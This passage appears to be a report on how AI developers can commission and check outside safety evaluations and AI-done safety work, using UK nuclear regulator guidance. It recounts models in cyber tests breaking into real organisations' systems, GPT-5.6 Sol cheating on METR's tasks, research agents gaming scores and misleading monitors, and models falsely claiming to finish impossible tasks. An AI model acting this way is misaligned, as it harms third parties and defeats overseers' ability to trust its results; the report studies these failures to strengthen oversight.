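The rule that commercial considerations must not override safety is important because contracting saves money immediately, while the company may not notice the lost expertise until it needs it. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum mentions Esso's plant at Longford, which had a fatal fire and explosion after key expertise was moved off site without enough thought about the consequences. Neither organization's guide estimates how much these decisions contributed.

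If an automated grader cost half as much as human graders and finished overnight, such a policy would let an AI developer choose it for those reasons, as long as the developer kept enough people who could tell when the grades were wrong. The developer could not dismiss the last of those people to save money or meet a release date.

ONR prefers direct employees but accepts embedded contractors if they work under the licensee's own arrangements and need no more supervision than an employee. The licensee also has to justify its balance of employees and contractors. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum wants enough direct employees to sustain the governance, design authority and intelligent customer functions, and suggests bringing important controlling and directing roles in-house. By ONR's criteria, a freelance tester who has worked in an AI developer's evaluation team for two years,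 under its procedures, might count as in-house expertise, but a specialist who visits for three weeks before each release would not.

### A vulnerability assessment for one small team

A developer that has the right people today may not have them next year. A vulnerability assessment examines what would happen if a key person, contractor or system became unavailable. ONR expects one wherever a licensee depends on a specialised contractor for essential safety work, and wants it to cover the posts with intelligent customer roles.

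A hypothetical developer plans to release a model in three months. One specialist on its staff designs its tests for deceptive behaviour. One outside evaluator tests each model before release. An in-house model grades the test conversations using instructions the specialist wrote, and the specialist checks a sample of the grades.

**Scarcity of the skill.** A skill's scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. A specialist could probably find work at any large developer, and an outside evaluator may be serving other developers at the same time. Apollo Research, for example, has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. For scarce skills, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum suggests keeping more people qualified or in training than the workload requires.

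A developer can run many copies of a grading model, but their grading may be unreliable even if the model was trained to answer safely. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks and asked them, before and after, to judge whether responses met a safety specification. The models' own answers became safer, but one model's judgement grew steadily worse and another's stayed around the level of random guessing. Both were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a frontier model may do better, but the developer has to test its grading ability separately.

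If a safety specialist leaves, even a highly skilled replacement would lack their knowledge of the developer's models, such as why the team abandoned an earlier test or which training data resembled the evaluation. Some nuclear licensees record structured interviews with experienced staff before they leave. A notice period may be too short for this, so the developer should start now, while the specialist has no plans to leave.

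**Dependence on one person or supplier.** "Singleton" is the nuclear industry's term for someone who is the only person with a particular technical capability. The specialist is a singleton, and if research takes up half the week, has less time for the role than the post suggests. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum advises licensees to allow for other duties, training, leave and sickness when calculating how many people they need.

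The developer also depends on one evaluator and one grading model, and the specialist is the only person who can judge the work of either. If the specialist leaves, the evaluator can still deliver a report and the model can still produce grades, but nobody at the developer can tell whether they are sound.

A deputy would help, though one who learned only from the specialist might have the same gaps. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) warns of "fault lines" in an organisation's competence when several post holders have similar shortfalls, so the developer should have the deputy spend time with other teams or the outside evaluator. ONR also says that people who certify others as competent must be competent themselves, so the developer needs to train and assess the deputy before the specialist leaves.

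**Time to replace.** Suppose a developer needs nine months to hire and train another specialist, four months to engage a second evaluator and six weeks to validate a different grading model. If release is three months away, the developer can replace only the grading model in time, and it needs the specialist to validate the new one. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) covers planning for medium- and long-term staffing needs. This planning matters most for posts like the specialist's, which take longer to fill than the developer's normal planning cycle.

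ONR wants a licensee to be able to explain what it would do if a contract ended, including whether its own staff could keep things safe until it found a replacement. It also expects arrangements to protect access to a Responsible Designer's knowledge in case of insolvency or takeover. An AI developer could ask its evaluator to leave a usable copy of its tests and methods with a trusted third party. The developer could also keep a second grading model ready, along with enough trained people to grade a sample by hand in case a safety pause takes both models out of use. If the specialist leaves before a deputy is ready, the safest option is to postpone the release.

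The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum suggests a colour code for the results: red for a weakness that needs immediate action and has no plan, amber for a plan under way, and green for a weakness under control. If the developer has begun talks with a second evaluator and already has a spare grading model, the assessment would look like this:

| Dependence | Rating on its own | Rating with the links considered | Next action |
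|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in deception evaluations | Red: no successor | Red | Appoint a deputy who builds tests and can challenge the specialist |
| Outside evaluator | Amber: talks with a second evaluator under way | Red: only the specialist can judge either evaluator's work | Have the deputy help to review the next report |
| In-house grading model | Green: a spare model is ready | Red: only the specialist can validate either model | Train the deputy and a second person to grade by hand |

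The developer would underestimate its risk if it rated each row separately. A second evaluator and a second model protect it if it loses a supplier or a system, but a competent deputy removes the weakness that all three rows share. Some nuclear licensees review such assessments every quarter and pass the results to a senior forum, which can notice when the same entry is red in repeated reviews.

### The least expertise for each safety function

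No source sets minimum expertise for an AI developer's safety functions. The entries in the table below are inferences from ONR's standard and from the arguments about judging and doing. "Judging" means that someone who understands the work but does not do it may be enough, and "practice" means that the developer should keep people who still do some of it. Some entries list two people so that the developer does not depend on a single expert.

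| Safety function | Least expertise to keep | Judging or practice | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (working out how a model could cause serious harm) | People who know the company's models and how staff and customers use them, with enough subject knowledge to question outside experts | Judging for specialist fields such as virology; practice for the company's own systems | Outsiders can supply the science, but they know less about the model and its uses |
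| Evaluation design | Two people who build tests and can tell what a given test would miss | Practice | Important choices may not show in the finished test |
| Interpretation of results | Two people who read the original conversations, can rerun part of the work and know which results share assumptions | Practice | A clean result is harder to check than a reported failure, and overlapping evidence is easy to overcount |
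| Alignment training | A team that can explain why the method should work and reproduce the main results | Practice | This is closest to the design authority's knowledge of why a design is as it is |
| Monitoring | People who can examine a sample of unflagged records as well as alerts, change the monitor and stop an AI agent | Judging for single alerts; practice for finding missed behaviour | An alert points to one action, while a missed action leaves no alert to check |
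| Release decision | Executives and directors who can explain the safety argument and its weakest evidence, and who can question the staff above directly | Judging | They need not run tests, but they must be able to reject a recommendation for good reasons |

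## Commissioning and accepting an outside evaluation

A developer with enough experts of its own still has to use them at the right moments: before it hires an evaluator, while the tests run and when the report arrives. ONR's five functions supply the order. For one outside evaluation they might look like this, by inference from what ONR expects of a licensee that buys a safety case:

| Function | What the developer's staff must know | Record it leaves | How failure shows |
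|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the need | Which claims the release decision depends on, and which of them the company cannot check alone | The question, and the decision that the answer will affect | The company repeats last year's tests on a model with new abilities |
| Specify the work | Which model version and safeguards to test, and what could go wrong during the test | A description of the setup that both sides have signed | The two sides later describe the setup differently |
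| Set standards | What a sound test measures, and how tests break | A check of sample tasks, made before the results arrive | Scores rise and nobody can say which ability has improved |
| Supervise and control | How the model behaves in long runs, and how to stop one | Checks before each run, alerts, and changes to the plan | The company learns of a problem from someone else, or months late |
| Review and accept | Which assumptions the result depends on | A signed decision that lists what the result can and cannot support | Managers quote one number without its conditions |

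### Choosing the question

The developer should start from the decision it has to make. Suppose it will release a model without extra cyber safeguards only if the model cannot break into a company's network on its own. Its security staff can test single steps of an attack but have no simulated network for testing a whole one, so they need an outside evaluator. The staff should write down in advance which result would change the release plan. If they ask only for "a cyber evaluation", managers can interpret almost any result as reassuring.

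It is harder to notice that a test is missing. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in its cyber tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Its models met those conditions by accident in tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. Staff who read transcripts of earlier evaluations are more likely to spot a gap like this than staff who see only the scores.

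### The tests that reached real companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during outside cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find hidden information in a simulated network. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several large developers, ran the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. They ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that Anthropic could measure what they were capable of.

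Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It checked 141,006 runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Three other developers had cases from Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it about a case on 29 July. Meta confirmed a case the next day without naming the model, which The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

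Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google learned of this from Irregular at the end of July but confirmed it publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) explains that Google had thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model did no damage. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the affected companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular then confirmed that the cases at all four developers were part of one issue.

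### Who was responsible for the configuration

The companies' accounts differ. In a statement to CNN, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI also located the error in the testing environment. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that neither had known the machines were online. It added that it was approaching the repairs as if it were responsible.

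Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real internet domain. Irregular attributes the clash to "human oversight". It says it made internet access available unintentionally, but adds that some realistic tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. Its remedies include a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers.

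None of these accounts includes the original specification, so an outsider cannot tell whether Irregular departed from an agreed setup or the two sides never properly agreed on one. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" and Irregular's remedy both suggest they never properly agreed. Irregular had built a different network from the one the prompt described, and apparently nobody compared the two. Under ONR's rule that a licensee remains accountable for its contractors' work, the developer would be accountable even if Irregular made every technical mistake.

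An intelligent customer would also want more than Irregular has published before accepting that the problem is fixed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that Irregular's postmortem has no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for verifying them. He also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: staff missed it, the domain was obscure, and new domains appear all the time. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one.

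In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) interprets the affair as a failure of supplier management rather than as four developers losing control of four models. The common supplier supports that interpretation, and Anthropic first judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but revised this judgement in September. It had initially relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of one run and made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A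 customer that ended its inquiry in July after blaming only the supplier would have missed the models' contribution to the incidents.

### Writing the specification

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards is now asked by Anthropic to commit to the following:

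- Run the tests in a hardened environment, by default without internet access, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, have the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other routes.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt.
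- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

A specification needs more detail when the evaluator deliberately gives models internet access. UK AISI did this in July so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. Its prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what other internet use was allowed. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found 19 events outside the intended limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. UK AISI thinks the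 missing instruction may have contributed to these events.

The developer should also record who approved any reduction in safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta how it governs decisions to weaken safeguards during evaluations. OpenAI says it will review how it assesses requests for weaker safeguards, along with its expectations for isolation, handling login credentials, when to stop a test and incident notification.

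Evaluators can be targets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be more serious. The specification should cover how the evaluator stores its keys and who can cancel them at night.

### Checking the test before relying on it

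An evaluator may run a well-isolated test that measures the wrong thing. SWE-bench Pro is a public benchmark that developers use to compare models. Its 731 public tasks come from the history of real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when the company stopped using an older version of the benchmark. Leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

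In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each of these several times, running the tests and reading models' attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have found faults that the filter missed.

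OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- Some tests reject correct solutions because they insist on details that the instructions never mention.
- Some instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Other instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three faults tend to make a model look weaker than it is, and the last makes it look stronger, so subtracting 30% would not correct the score. The top score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. At least 56 passes, and possibly more than 100, must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already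 dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

If a test of dangerous capabilities rejects correct answers, the model appears less dangerous than it is, and the developer may leave out necessary safeguards. OpenAI uses evaluations to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case.

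A developer can find a fault this common without a full audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 20 has about a 96% chance of containing at least three broken ones. The reviewers must be good enough to recognise them, which is one reason to keep people who build tests. They should form their own view, as OpenAI's engineers did, before they see the results of an automated review or the supplier's opinion. A developer that had checked SWE-bench Pro this way before adopting it could have asked for repairs or chosen another test.

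### Supervising the runs

Anthropic had monitored some of its high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a 10% sample would have had less than a 50% chance. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read only the start of a transcript would probably have missed them.

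Irregular also points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour the test calls for. Traffic that leaves the test network is easier to judge, because in a sealed environment there should be almost none. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest known incident went undiscovered for roughly seven months.

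Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His letter also cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models' unauthorised communication in late May but had not escalated it. The supervisor of an evaluation therefore needs the authority to stop it, or a quick way to reach someone with that authority.

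Automated monitoring helps if people do not depend on it alone. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One type that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A developer that wants results this quickly has to check the environment beforehand, because there will be little time to investigate anything odd.

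### Reading the result

A developer can specify and supervise an evaluation well and still misread the result. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own suite of software tasks. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can run.

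The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a reader would have to assume |
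|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done those tasks honestly |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Finding a loophole takes the same ability as doing the task |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the five disputed tasks gives 60%, but based on only five tasks. The first rate is below the 50% threshold at that task length and the other two are above it, so changing the scoring rule can change the estimated horizon substantially.

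Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that quoting only 11.3 hours would place GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Quoting 270 hours would credit it with tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. The middle figure is a poor compromise because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of its interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

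METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion does not follow from any single number in the report, and OpenAI could not treat it as independent confirmation of the scores it had shared.

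The evaluation also concentrated on capabilities. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out. A developer that saw fewer incidents in a newer version would need other evidence before calling it safer.

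### Recording acceptance

The acceptance record for an evaluation should show what the developer will rely on the result for, because a report may be good enough for one decision and not for another. If OpenAI had filled in such a record for METR's evaluation, it might have looked like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Could GPT-5.6 Sol fully automate AI research or reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement? |
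| Models and access | The final version and one that METR calls "railfree", with the models' raw reasoning |
| Measured result | No robust time horizon: three estimates, which depend on how METR treats cheating |
| Basis of the conclusion | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend |
| Can support | With other evidence, the view that the model is not far beyond the state of the art |
| Cannot support | An independently measured horizon of 11.3 hours, or a claim that METR tested the model's alignment in depth |
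| Further work | Read the cheating attempts, close the loopholes with METR and repeat the affected tasks |
| Accepted by | A named employee who can explain the entries above without METR's help |

The employee can accept the work without agreeing with its conclusion. If the tests were unsound, the employee can refuse the report but should keep it on file with the reasons for refusing it, so that nobody can quietly reject unwelcome findings and hire another evaluator. The acceptance should lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards enough to affect the result.

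### Control and independence

An evaluator's report is useful to the public only if the developer has not directed what it says, which limits how closely the developer can supervise the work. The conflict eases once the developer decides separately what it may control:

| Matter | May the developer specify it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the test | Yes | The rules should not prevent the evaluator from asking hard questions |
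| Access and security | Yes | The evaluator may report what it asked for and did not get |
| Scope | Yes, for the developer's own question | The evaluator may add questions and say what it left out |
| Method | Minimum standards | The evaluator may choose different or harder tests |
| Conclusions | No | The developer may point out factual errors |
| Publication | No | The developer may ask for narrow redactions and time to fix a dangerous flaw |

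The case for letting a developer control an outside evaluation is strongest on test safety. The companies whose systems the models entered had never agreed to take part in a test, and being independent does not entitle an evaluator to put them at risk. The conditions that Anthropic introduced in August all concern how evaluators run their tests rather than what they find.

Scope is less clear-cut. The developer knows which decision it has to make, and an evaluation without limits could take months. But a company that chooses every question or withholds access can steer the evaluator away from its weakest areas. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly addresses this, since Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the cyber incidents goes further by allowing METR to read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and allowing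 employees to share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but the agreement would be stronger if it gave METR a right to more time.

Developers know things about their models that an outsider does not, so they can improve an evaluator's conclusions by correcting mistakes. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR described this process in an appendix, so readers can see that the two sides influenced each other. It also said that it considered Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. If the developer could require changes, readers could not tell the evaluator's judgement from the developer's.

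Publication is the most contested matter. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve METR's post. METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In defense of the arrangement, METR argues that developers can share technical details more freely if those details go no further, and that it is reasonable for developers to check a report for trade secrets. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

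The informal understanding seems to have worked in this case. It would offer little protection if an evaluator found something that could delay a profitable release, and outsiders could not tell whether the developer had blocked a finding or the evaluator had found no problem. A written contract should therefore limit the developer's review to confidential and dangerous details, and let the evaluator say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction.

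Customers can also influence publication without a veto, because a supplier that hopes for further work has a reason to wait for them. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its account to follow public comments from all the relevant customers. Google had known about its own cases since late July but did not comment publicly until September. In the meantime, other developers and the public could not see how far the problem extended. An evaluator should be free to warn others about a fault in its own tests as soon as the people at risk know, even if one customer would prefer silence.

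A developer that wants full control of a test can buy it as an ordinary service, direct the work closely and publish the result as its own, but it should not then call the result an independent evaluation.

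## Commissioning and accepting safety work done by AI systems

ONR wrote its five functions with contractors in mind. They still apply when an AI system does the work, but AI systems differ from contractors in ways that make the functions harder to carry out.

A contractor has a reason to take care because careless work can lose it money, customers or its reputation. An AI system carries no liability and has nothing comparable to lose. The company that uses it remains accountable for the work, as it does when it hires a contractor. ONR (2024) restates this rule in a policy paper on AI in the nuclear industry.

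AI systems also produce more than people can read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agents' work for each eight-hour day a person works.

A developer may have one model check another's work, but the two may miss the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data or are copies of the same model.

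The AI system that does the safety work is sometimes also the system being tested, or is closely related to it. A developer can easily end up in this position by using its best model for everything, though few companies would let a contractor be the only inspector of its own equipment.

### Deciding what to hand over

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 give some idea of which safety work AI agents can do. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

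In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, built agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and receive a score.

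The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that holds conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour.

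For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may be luck, and a researcher with 150 attempts might have done much better too.

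In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to improve. The agents had to investigate the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for computing. The researchers who had written the papers then graded what the agent wrote.

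They rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team, since 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents mainly lacked judgement. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no internal signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In the persona study, the agent planned to explore for up to 48 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

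Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one experiment and badly in the other, so the task probably explains much of the difference. People had defined success in advance for the alignment methods, whereas the agents working on the NeurIPS questions had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. A developer can therefore delegate the search for a method more confidently than the choice of tests used to judge it.

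The first function, recognising the need for work, is the hardest to hand over. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. An agent that works by improving benchmark scores can't address such a failure until someone notices it and builds a test for it.

### Specifying the task and its standards

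An agent that is searching for a higher score may take any shortcut that the specification leaves open. Chen and colleagues closed several of them in the software itself:

- Before training, each agent wrote a short paper on its method. The software then froze the paper, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result.
- A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
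- Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail.
- Approval covered only that exact code, and the evaluator refused to score anything else.
- The operating system kept the unseen benchmark out of the agents' reach.

The agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten they built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor (some runs involved more than one of these). Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 runs. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only its favourable runs.

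Kirgis and colleagues put more of their rules into written instructions. Their agents ignored instructions on how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, and both agents exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A developer should therefore enforce rules in software wherever it can and check compliance with the rest separately.

The specification should also let the agent report that it could not do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Allowing the agent to report failure may not stop this, but without that option it has no honest way to respond to an impossible task.

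Developers need to set standards with particular care when the agent submits the best of many attempts. If 150 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points above the true value. The developer should therefore retrain the winning method from new random starting points and then test it on something that wasn't used to select it. Chen and colleagues took the second step by using the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and keeping Petri for the final test.

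### Supervising agents while they work

Many of the successes that developers credit to AI agents include some human work. OpenAI reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure therefore depends on the classifier's judgement and does not cover work whose success is hard to establish, which includes a good deal of alignment research.

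The developer should log each time a person intervenes in an agent's work, and why. Anyone who sees only the finished output may conclude that the agent succeeded without help, and cut the supervision it needed. If a researcher had to stop an agent from testing the wrong model, the person who accepts the work should know, because the agent may have repeated the mistake later.

Supervision can also thin out without anyone deciding that it should. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about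 twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers were also doing more than before, as the number with a written human review rose from 39 to about 65.

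He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. But that measure misses defects that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only ordinary software at one company. Customers often complain when such software is faulty, whereas a faulty safety evaluation may have no visible effect until a model does serious harm, so an absence of complaints is less reassuring for an AI developer.

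He and colleagues recommend planning capacity for reviewing code alongside capacity for writing it, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. For safety work, a developer could limit how many results its agents deliver each week, based on how many its staff can properly review.

### How many outputs to read

When nobody can read everything, the developer has to read a sample. Let p be the share of outputs with a serious flaw, d the probability that the reader notices the flaw in a flawed output, and n the number of outputs read at random. The chance of finding at least one flaw is then 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If 1% of outputs are seriously flawed, the chances are:

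| Outputs read | Reader notices every flaw | Reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| 598 | 99.8% | 95.0% |

A manager who reads 50 outputs and finds nothing wrong can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the flaw rate is below about 6%, and that assumes the manager notices every flaw. If the manager notices half the flaws, the limit is about 12%.

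The table also shows how much reading expertise saves. A reader who catches every flaw has to read 299 outputs for a 95% chance of finding one, while a reader who misses half the flaws has to read 598. At two hours per output, the reading would take about 15 working weeks instead of 30.

AI systems tend to repeat their mistakes, which makes the mistakes easier to find for a reader who can recognise them. If an automated grader wrongly passes a certain kind of lie in a fifth of the conversations it marks, a competent reader has about a 96% chance of catching the error within 14 conversations. But a reader who cannot recognise that kind of lie will miss it however many conversations they read.

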